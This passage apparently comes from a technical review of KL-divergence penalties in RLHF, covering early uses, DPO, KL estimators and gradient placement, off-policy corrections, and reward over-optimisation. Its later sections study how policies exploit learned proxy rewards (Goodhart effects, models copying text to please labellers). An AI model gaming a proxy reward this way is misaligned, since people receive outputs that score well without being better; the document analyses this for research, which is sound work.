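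Jaques and colleagues wanted the penalty because hand-written rewards often can't be trusted, while data alone can be biased or leave out important rules. They also wanted varied output. Their coefficients look large next to the later ones, but some of their rewards were large too. The melody network lost 100 each time it repeated a note excessively. They settled on 0.5 because those melodies sounded best. When they trained a network on the music rules alone, it lost nearly everything learned from real melodies. The notes it chose had a typical probability of 0.026 under the original network, about what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give.

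The KL penalty did not make up for gaps in the rules. In the molecule task, the network could score well by producing the one-letter molecule "N" over and over, or an endless chain of carbon atoms. Jaques and colleagues added further penalties to the reward to discourage this.

Ziegler and colleagues used a reward model instead of hand-written rules, and PPO instead of the earlier paper's variants of Q-learning. They penalised divergence because the reward model was unreliable and the text had to stay coherent, and they also wanted the penalty to act as an entropy bonus. In the style tasks, they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a target of 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so these targets allowed about 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token.

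A test with a known reward made it possible to estimate what the Gibbs policy would earn. After two million sampled continuations, the length of the main runs, PPO still earned clearly less, and longer training closed most of the gap. How far a policy moves from the reference policy therefore depends on the length of training as well as on β.

Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. They suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. Adjusting β cannot fix a mismatch between what labellers were meant to judge and what they actually judged. Ziegler and colleagues also found that collecting labels continuously while the policy trained made quality control hard, and they recommended collecting them in batches.

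Stiennon and colleagues took up that recommendation and stayed in close contact with their labellers. They measured divergence from a model already trained to summarise Reddit posts, rather than from a general pretrained model. They wanted the penalty to keep summaries close to those the reward model had seen, encourage exploration and stop the policy collapsing onto one kind of output. They also gave the value network its own parameters, because training a shared network can damage the policy early in training.

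Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summarisation to following instructions in general. They say they use the penalty to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model (discussed in a later section). They tested several values of β, and people rated the results best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly at both 0 and 2. This is fairly direct evidence that some penalty helps when the reward is learned from preferences, although it comes from one reward model and one family of language models.

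The same paper reports that, despite the penalty, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests after reinforcement learning. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test given with a few worked examples in the prompt, the largest model's score fell from 69.8 to 52.0. In the smallest model, raising β to 2, a hundred times the usual value, did not reverse such losses, even with the original GPT-3 as the reference, and it greatly reduced the reward.

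Training the model to predict text from GPT-3's original pretraining data alongside each PPO update brought the largest model's SQuAD score back to 69.9. A likely reason this pretraining was needed is that the penalty covers only responses to the training prompts, most of which asked for writing, answers or ideas, so it does not penalise changes in how the model handles other kinds of input.

Later methods have removed other parts of the pipeline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value network and instead compares each response's score with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. Some developers drop the penalty when answers can be checked automatically. Direct preference optimisation removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

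### How strong is a β of 0.05?

The Bradley–Terry model gives β a concrete meaning, because it measures reward in log-odds of preference. If people prefer one summary to another by three to one, its reward is higher by log 3, or 1.10. At β = 0.05, that difference pays for 22 nats of divergence, and at β = 0.02 it pays for 55. (This does not apply to the rescaled rewards of Ziegler and colleagues.)

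The ratio rule from earlier in the report makes the point more sharply. Putting log-odds into it gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = ( π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) ) × ( P(a ≻ b)/P(b ≻ a) )^(1/β).

At β = 1, a three-to-one preference for summary a over summary b triples the odds of a against b. At β = 0.05, it multiplies them by 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion, so the exact optimal policy would almost never produce b, even though a quarter of people prefer it.

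So the coefficients in use would be weak penalties if training reached the optimum. Trained policies are probably much less extreme than the optimal policy, partly because training stops well before the optimum, as it did for Ziegler and colleagues, and partly because neural networks can't adjust the probability of each response separately.

### Direct preference optimisation

The pipeline fits a reward to the comparisons and then searches for the best policy for that reward. Because the Gibbs formula already links the reward to its best policy, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) fits the policy to the comparisons directly.

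Start from the Gibbs policy, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The log-partition is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Subtracting one from the other cancels log Z(x):

P(y_w ≻ y_l) = σ( β log( π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

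The right-hand side contains no reward. Replacing π* with the policy in training, π, and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] ).

This is the reward model's loss from the second stage, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Training needs only a fixed set of comparisons and the probabilities of the two responses in each comparison under the policy and the reference, so it doesn't require generating new text.

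To see the numbers for one pair, suppose β = 0.1 and the two responses have these log-probabilities:

| Response | Log-probability under the reference | Under the policy | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Rejected | −38 | −41 | −3 |

The gap between the log ratios is 5 nats. Multiplying by β = 0.1 gives a margin of 0.5, so the implied probability that people choose the preferred response is σ(0.5), or 62 per cent. The loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Before training, when the policy equals the reference, the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for every pair.

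Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β σ(−margin). For this pair, the weight has fallen from 0.05 at the start to 0.038. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that the text can degenerate if every pair has the same weight.

Replacing the reward with a log ratio loses no generality in principle. "Direct Preference Optimization" proves that if the reference gives every response some probability, every reward function equals the log ratio for some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. The log ratio is the version of the reward whose log-partition is zero.

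In their experiments on generating positive film reviews, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every divergence from the reference, even when PPO could use the true reward. On Reddit summaries, people preferred DPO's output to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the film-review test suited DPO because the reference had written all the responses in the comparisons. In the 2026 measurements by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, described earlier, both methods fell well below the best possible reward.

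### What holds a DPO policy near the reference?

In the original objective, β is the weight on the KL divergence, while in DPO it converts log ratios into log-odds of preference. These two uses of β agree if there are unlimited comparisons covering every response and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, because the policy with the lowest loss is then exactly the Gibbs policy for that β.

A larger β still keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, because a smaller change in probabilities is enough to explain the same preference. For a three-to-one preference, the log ratios of the two responses must differ by 11 nats at β = 0.1 but by only 2.2 at β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for Reddit summaries, and said they had hardly tuned β.

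However, the loss has no separate penalty term for divergence. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model. With a limited set of comparisons, this implicit constraint can fail in two ways.

Most pairs receive only one judgement. The data for such a pair contain no preference for the rejected response, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. The best fit is a policy that never gives the rejected response, for any β. If many people had judged the same pair and split three to one, the loss would be lowest at a margin of log 3.

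The loss also depends only on the responses that were compared. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the only data are one judgement that A is better than B.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL from reference | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| B removed, the others in proportion | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0 |
| B removed, almost everything on C | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 2.23 | 0 |

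The last two policies fit the data perfectly at any β. But one of them almost always gives C, which nobody has judged, and makes the preferred response fifty times less likely than it was. This can happen because the loss depends on the gap between two log ratios, so the preferred response can become less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

A trained model may not end up there, because training starts at the reference policy, gives each pair less weight as its margin grows, and stops after a limited number of steps. These restraints come from how the training runs rather than from the loss.

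Unlike DPO, an explicit penalty applies to whatever the policy generates during training. A policy that drifted towards C would produce C and be penalised for it. At the optimum, the penalty cannot exceed the gain in expected reward, because otherwise the reference would score higher on the penalised objective. If the scores have a range of width B, the divergence is therefore at most B/β. With a range of 6 and β = 0.05, that is 120 nats. This limit is loose, but DPO on a finite dataset has none. The explicit penalty still has a weakness, since the reward model must estimate a score for C, and if the estimate is too high, the policy may move towards C despite the penalty.

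## How is the divergence estimated in training, and is the gradient right?

The divergence in the penalty is an average over every response the policy might give, which is too many to list. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, note that efficient exact algorithms exist for some very simple text generators, but they do not expect one for neural language models. Developers therefore estimate the divergence from the responses the policy has already produced. Training also needs the gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights, and an estimator that is correct for the divergence can still give the wrong gradient.

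### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, compares three estimators that most training libraries now offer. For a token or response y sampled from π, let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y). Then

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

The first, k1, is the log ratio from the definition of KL divergence. It is *unbiased*, meaning its average over samples from π is the true divergence. But it is negative whenever the reference gives y a higher probability than the policy does, so an estimate from a few samples is noisy and can be below zero.

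k2 is never negative, and every sample indicates how far apart the two policies are. It is biased, though only slightly when the policies are close.

k3 adds ρ − 1 to k1. The average of ρ under π is the sum of the reference's probabilities, which is 1, so the addition averages zero and k3 is unbiased too. Statisticians call such a term a *control variate*. It tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels some of the noise. And since log ρ is at most ρ − 1, k3 is never negative.

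Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The table compares the estimators for a policy that gives A a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.9. The standard deviations are for a single sample.

| | Mean (A at 60%) | Standard deviation | Mean (A at 90%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True KL | 0.0201 | | 0.368 | |
| k1 | 0.0201 | 0.199 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
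| k2 | 0.0199 | 0.004 | 0.285 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.0201 | 0.005 | 0.368 | 0.67 |

When the policy is near the reference, k1 needs about 1,300 times as many samples as k3 for the same precision. Further away, k3 loses its advantage and k2 is 23 per cent too low. Schulman found a similar pattern with normal distributions. At a divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true divergence for k1 and 1.4 times for k3. At 0.5 nats, it was 2 times for k1 and 1.7 times for k3.

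Schulman concluded that k3 appears strictly better than k2, but k3 can become very large when a sample is much less likely under the policy than under the reference, because it includes ρ. The problem is worst for whole responses. If a response is 20 nats less likely under the policy than under the reference, k3 contains a term of e²⁰, or about 485 million, while k2 is 200. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 for this reason, and found it the most robust of the three estimators when training a model to solve Sudoku.

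Another way to reduce noise is to compute the KL divergence exactly at each position and sample only the text that leads up to it. This is possible because a language model outputs the probability of every possible next token. Amini and colleagues propose an estimator of this kind. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) confirms that their estimator reduces variance for real models, but disproves the claim that it never increases variance. In the counterexample, k1 equals the true divergence of 0.69 nats for every two-token response, while their estimator gives 0.14 or 1.24 with equal probability.

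### The gradient has two parts

Let k be any unbiased estimator. Changing the network's weights changes both the value of k for each response and how often the policy gives that response. By the product rule,

∇E_π[k] = Σ_y π(y) ∇k(y) + Σ_y k(y) ∇π(y) = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇log π].

Training code often includes only one of these terms, depending on where the programmer puts the estimator k. If k is in the loss, the function that the software differentiates, it contributes only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed. If k is in the reward, the software treats it as a fixed number for each response and does not differentiate it. Reinforcement learning then makes heavily penalised responses less likely, which gives the second term.

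For k1, the first term is zero:

E_π[∇k1] = Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The second term is therefore the whole gradient, so putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, as in the early RLHF setup described in the previous section. Putting k1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty, whatever the value of β.

For k3, the −log ρ part again averages to zero, which leaves

E_π[∇k3] = E_π[∇ρ] = −E_π[ρ ∇log π] = −E_ref[∇log π] = ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

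This is the gradient of the forward KL, not the reverse KL that k3 estimates. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that this penalty is accidental, since it comes entirely from the control variate, which was added only to reduce noise. Doubling the control variate would leave the estimate unbiased but double the penalty.

Putting k3 in the reward gives the gradient of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL. The k2 estimator is biased, but its gradient is correct when used in the loss, because differentiating it gives log(π/π_ref) ∇log π.

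The table gives the expected gradient of each version with respect to the log-odds of A in the two-token example. A positive value means the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference.

| Estimator and placement | A at 60% | A at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient of the reverse KL | 0.097 | 0.198 |
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | 0.097 | 0.198 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.400 |
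| k3 in the reward | −0.003 | −0.202 |
| k3 in both | 0.097 | 0.198 |

Putting k3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference. If the policy gives A 90 per cent of the time and the reference gives it 50 per cent of the time, k3 is 2.39 for B and only 0.14 for A. Training therefore makes B even rarer, which raises its penalty further. If the reference instead gave A 90 per cent of the time and the policy 50 per cent, k3 in the reward would push the policy towards the reference, but at about a quarter of the correct strength.

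### k3 in the loss has a different best policy

GRPO uses k3 in the loss, so this version matters most in practice. For a single choice, it replaces the Gibbs policy with a different optimum. Tang and Munos give the formula

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Here are the two optima for the earlier three-response example, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

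| Penalty | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (Gibbs policy) | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Reverse KL (Gibbs policy) | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Forward KL | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.85 |

As β falls, the probability of poor responses shrinks exponentially under the Gibbs policy, but only in proportion to β under the forward KL. At β = 0.25, the worst response is nearly 40 times as likely under the forward KL as under the Gibbs policy. The earlier results on β log Z, the ratio rule and the frontier therefore do not apply to a policy trained with the forward KL.

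The loss usually contains one estimate per token, so k3 gives the gradient of a forward KL at each position, but on text sampled from the policy. A forward KL between whole responses would use text sampled from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the resulting gradient does not correspond to any standard divergence between whole responses.

Even with k2, a token-by-token loss is incomplete because it ignores an early token's effect on later penalties, which the chain rule includes. In the earlier two-token example, where the second choice arises only after B, the optimal policy incurs a further 1.27 nats of divergence on average after choosing B. A token-level loss leaves this out and so misses 46 per cent of the gradient on the first token. Putting k1 in the reward avoids the problem if each token's total includes all later penalties, while k2 does so only if we apply it to the log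 ratio of the whole response.

### Does the wrong gradient matter in practice?

Tang and Munos found that the difference between using k3 in the loss and using the correct gradient depends on how far the policy is from the reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with β = 0.001. The two methods gave about the same reward at each divergence. The policy stayed close to the reference, where the two directions of KL divergence nearly agree, as in the 60 per cent column above. With k1 in the loss, the policy had to diverge the most to reach a given reward, as we would expect if k1 applies no penalty.

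They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the reverse KL between them, starting from a large divergence. Training with k3 in the loss made little progress. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, and the full sequence gradient reduced it faster.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*, testing k1 and k3 in each of the two placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with the starting model as the reference and β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Training was *on-policy*, meaning that every update used responses from the current policy.

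| Configuration | Gradient for the whole-response reverse KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Biased (token-level forward KL) | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Biased (zero on average) | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Biased (reverse minus token-level forward) | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

With k1 in the loss, Qwen became unstable at β = 1, and Llama became unstable at every β except 0.1. Where Qwen stayed stable, its scores were close to those without a penalty. Both results fit the derivation, in which the term adds only noise, scaled by β. Shah and colleagues suggest that high bias and variance caused the collapses with k3 in the reward. A more specific explanation, based on the two-token example, is that the penalty drives the probability of rare tokens towards zero.

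Both stable configurations learned the task, but k1 in the reward produced more accurate models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was on average 6.21 per cent higher in relative terms on two sets of mathematics problems, and 19.06 per cent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. Llama gained more in mathematics (15.94 per cent) than on the science questions (3.65 per cent).

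Another experiment suggests that the gradient is responsible, rather than the choice of estimator. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss restores the term missing from the gradient. In shorter Qwen runs at β = 0.1, this did better than k3 in the loss alone and, on the science questions, better than k1 in the reward.

However, the strength of the penalty can differ at the same β. In the two-token example with A at 90 per cent, k3 in the loss gives a gradient twice as large as the correct one. Larger values of β lowered scores in both configurations, so part of the gain from k1 in the reward may come from a weaker effective penalty. A comparison at equal divergence would separate the two explanations. Shah and colleagues measured the forward KL and the entropy of the trained models, but found that neither explained the difference in performance.

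*What Broke & Why* (2026), a review of lessons from practice, notes that nearly every GRPO implementation still puts k3 in the loss. It recommends putting the penalty in the reward until libraries adopt the correction described next.

### Data from an older copy of the model

So far, the samples have come from the policy being updated, but in practice they often come from a slightly different one. Developers usually generate a large batch of responses and make several updates from it, so every update after the first uses samples from an older policy. In *asynchronous* training, some machines keep generating responses while others update the model, and the copy that generates can be many updates behind. Fast generation software also rounds numbers differently from training software, so the two can compute different probabilities even when the weights are identical.

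Let π_old be the policy that produced the samples. The standard correction multiplies each sample's k by an *importance weight*, w = π/π_old, because E_old[w k] = E_π[k]. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO applies such a weight to the reward term but not to the KL term. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model trained with GRPO, multiplies k3 by this weight and states that doing so makes the gradient unbiased.

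We can check this by writing out the weighted estimator:

w k3 = π_ref/π_old − w + w log(π/π_ref).

The first term does not depend on the current weights. Differentiating the other two, the parts without a logarithm cancel, leaving

∇(w k3) = w log(π/π_ref) ∇log π.

This is the correct gradient for one token, with an importance weight w. The weight helps even when the samples come from the current policy. There w equals 1, but its derivative is not zero, and differentiating it supplies the term that is missing when k3 is used in the loss without the weight.

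The correction also removes the instability that the DeepSeek report describes. Suppose a token has probability 1 per cent under the old copy of the policy, 10 per cent under the reference and 0.01 per cent under the current policy. Plain k3 in the loss pushes the token's log-probability up with a weight of ρ = 1,000, and the correction reduces that weight to 0.07.

The unbiasedness holds only token by token. The preceding text still comes from the old copy, and each token's effect on later penalties is still missing. An exact correction for whole responses would multiply all the token weights together. If each of 1,000 tokens is just 1 per cent more likely under the current policy, the product is about 21,000, so a few responses would dominate the estimate. The usual remedy is to clip the weights, which makes the gradient biased again.

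*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of the k3 estimator with the gradient of k2. This gradient is correct at the token level for samples from the current policy, but incorrect for samples from an older policy if they are used without importance weights.

The missing term is zero if the penalty is an average over a fixed distribution. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) explains that differentiating k1 or k3 then gives the correct gradient, because the weights being trained do not affect the sampling. StableReinforce, a method from Thinking Machines Lab, penalises KL(π_old‖π) in this way, using k1 by default. But like PPO's limit on each update, this penalty does not keep the policy near the original reference.

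Zhang and colleagues derived correctly weighted losses for both directions of the KL divergence and tested them on Qwen3-4B. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, their best results with one family of losses were 52 per cent for the reverse KL and 50 per cent for the forward KL. GRPO reached 41 per cent, and DAPO, a variant without a KL penalty, reached 47 per cent. They also changed the clipping and periodically reset the reference policy, so the weights may not explain all of the improvement. On the 2024 AIME the forward KL did better than the reverse, so these tests do not show that either direction is better once the gradient is right.

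Shah and colleagues also tested their four configurations in asynchronous training, where all four have biased gradients. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, with β = 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (roughly, how many updates the generating copy may lag behind). They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. Training was unstable without a penalty, with k1 in the loss and with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward again gave better final scores on the mathematics and science tests.

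### Fitting the Gibbs formula instead

KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO), the regression method by Zhang described earlier, avoids importance weights altogether. Write μ for the policy that generated the data, which also serves as the reference, and ℓ(y) for log(π(y)/μ(y)). KLPO fits the Gibbs formula, β ℓ(y) = r(y) − c, by least squares. The unknown normaliser c = β log Z is the intercept, and its best-fitting value for the current policy is E_μ[r] + β KL(μ‖π). When we substitute this into the average squared error, E_μ[ (β ℓ − r + c)² ], the error becomes

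Var_μ( r − β ℓ ),

and the normaliser is gone. Adding a constant to every value does not change a variance, so the loss no longer depends on c. The variance is zero only when r − βℓ is the same for every response, which is exactly the Gibbs condition. In the three-response example at β = 1, it is 0.45 when the policy equals the reference, 0.02 for the uniform policy and zero for the Gibbs policy.

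Zhang shows that the gradient of this regression is the gradient of the KL-regularised objective without the importance weight on each sample. The old policy's probabilities enter only through a logarithm. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1 per cent more likely under the new policy than under the old one, the regression uses a log ratio of about 10 instead of a weight of 21,000.

However, estimating a variance requires at least two responses to the same prompt, which takes a lot of time and compute when a response is a long session with a web browser or other tools. Zhang's main proposal is therefore a token-level version that replaces the reward with each token's advantage under μ. Advantages average zero under μ, so the best c at each position is β KL(μ‖π) for the next token. We can compute this from the two models' next-token probabilities, or estimate it without bias by drawing a few extra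 tokens from μ. Zhang also proves that the final reward can replace the unknown advantages without changing the expected gradient, so one response per prompt is enough.

But the token-level version has a different target policy. It tilts each token by its advantage under the old policy, the shortcut that made the wrong first token more likely in the earlier two-token example. Later updates may correct such errors, because μ is refreshed during training. However, data from several old copies pull the policy towards several targets at once, and nothing in the objective keeps the policy near the original model. Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work.

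*Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar regression but keeps a separate reference policy. It replaces the unknown c with an estimate of J(π), the current value of the objective, calculated from the other responses to the same prompt. This works because J(π) equals β log Z when π is the Gibbs policy. The method needs several responses per prompt and reintroduces importance weights for old data. The paper reports better results than existing methods on mathematics and programming problems.

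## Does the penalty prevent reward over-optimisation?

A learned reward is most accurate for responses similar to its training data, and reinforcement learning finds responses with erroneously high rewards as readily as good ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes limiting the damage from such errors as the penalty's main purpose.

The three-response example shows the problem if its rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C are only a proxy and C is really worth 0, like A. The expected gold reward is then the probability of B.

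| β | KL from reference | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (reference) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 1.12 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 2.02 | 1.94 | 0.05 |

As β decreases down the table, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward peaks at β ≈ 1.12 and then falls. At β = 0.5 the penalty still applies, but the policy is already worse than the reference. So the penalty prevents over-optimisation only if β is large enough, and we can't work out how large without knowing the gold rewards.

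### How gold reward changes with divergence

Measuring curves like this with human judges would be very expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the objective did not limit how far the policy drifted from its starting point.

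In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. Writing d for √KL(π‖π_ref), the gain in gold reward closely followed

d (a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a gives the initial benefit of optimisation and b the strength of over-optimisation. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and has lost its whole gain by the time the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and has lost its whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the reference, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

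Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold reward reached a higher peak, at a larger divergence. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

A KL divergence that is safe for one training method may not be safe for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same stage of optimisation. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy reward or the true reward, while a small, targeted change can alter the policy's behaviour a great deal.

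Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several values of β. All the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against divergence, and a larger β only made a run settle at an earlier point on it, an effect they call "akin to early stopping". At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. We would expect the higher proxy reward because the Gibbs policy has the highest proxy reward for its divergence.

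This result comes from one set of experiments, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift, even at β = 0. If the result holds generally, a penalty can still prevent over-optimisation by stopping the policy before the peak, but a developer could do as well by stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence.

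Random error in the proxy would not cause this decline. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent normal noise of equal variance, each unit of proxy gain brings half a unit of gold gain, however far the optimisation goes. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

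Fresh data should therefore delay the decline. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds and using a new reward model for each round adds b d log k to the final gold reward.

### Direct preference methods over-optimise too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones written by people, and its preferences stood in for the gold reward.

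As β fell and the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. With weak penalties, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, and further training made them worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, though a quadratic in √KL fitted them about as well as the formula did. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation, and the largest IPO model hardly over-optimised.

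The likely cause is that the DPO loss doesn't constrain responses outside the dataset, as an earlier example showed. Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with a single comparison, and all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data. In the language models, training statistics were little help in detecting over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy in predicting preferences was closely related to summary quality.

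### How much optimisation can the data support?

Aouad and colleagues give a formula for how the safe divergence depends on the amount of preference data, which the curves of Gao and colleagues don't provide. In the idealised model described earlier, the gain in gold reward is at most of order √min{log M, K} for M comparisons and a KL budget of K.

The K part is the familiar σ√(2K) bound. The M part comes from counting the responses that the comparisons cover. Each comparison provides information only about its two responses, so M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. If each is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, about 2pM of them are candidates for that prompt. Even a learner who knew which candidate was best could expect no more than the expected maximum of that many normal draws, which exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

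A simple design achieves about 71 per cent of this bound when p is near 1 and M is large. It compares every pair among √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking, and then chooses the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. It also works with noisy labels, because each response appears in many comparisons and the noise averages out.

The KL budget should therefore grow like log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes some of the data. This rule doesn't give the budget's actual value, because p, which describes how far judgements on one prompt carry over to others, is unknown for real datasets.

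The bound implies that extra budget is useless, but it doesn't imply that extra budget lowers the gold reward. In this model, the ideal proxy is the average gold reward given the data. Its expected value equals the expected gold reward for every policy that uses the data, so optimising it with a larger budget never lowers the expected gold reward. The decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from proxies that fall short of this ideal.

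The close fit to √(log M) described earlier also held in other settings. Aouad and colleagues took 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and used the proxy to select among them, either by best-of-n or by reweighting them as the Gibbs policy would. Both methods gave nearly the same fits, and R² was still 0.97 for the largest proxy. Noise that changed a third of the labels lowered this R² to about 0.95. But Aouad and colleagues trained no policy and used no human labels, and their best-of-n tests stopped at 8 nats. They also fitted the height of the peak in gold reward, not the divergence at which it occurs, so the budget rule rests mainly on the theory.

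### Heavy-tailed errors

The σ√(2K) bound assumes that very high rewards are very rare under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues study reward models whose errors break this assumption. They write the proxy reward as the true value of a response plus an error. A reward is *heavy-tailed* if, as t grows, the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than exp(−ct) for every positive c.

For example, suppose that a response from the reference policy has a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1, and that all extreme scores are errors. A policy can raise its expected proxy reward by 10 if it gives responses that score above some threshold slightly more often and otherwise behaves like the reference. The last column of the table gives the σ√(2K) bound for the true value, assuming that the true value is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1.

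| Threshold | How often the policy exceeds it | KL from reference | Largest possible change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7% | 0.68 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.67% | 0.098 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.067% | 0.013 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00067% | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The gain in proxy reward is the same in every row, but the KL divergence needed to achieve it falls towards zero. The same construction works for a gain of 1,000 or a million. Any positive limit on KL therefore allows arbitrarily high proxy reward, and some policies achieve enormous proxy reward while remaining no better than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

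Raising β does not help when the reward's tail under the reference policy is so heavy that the log-partition function is infinite at every β, because no Gibbs policy then exists.

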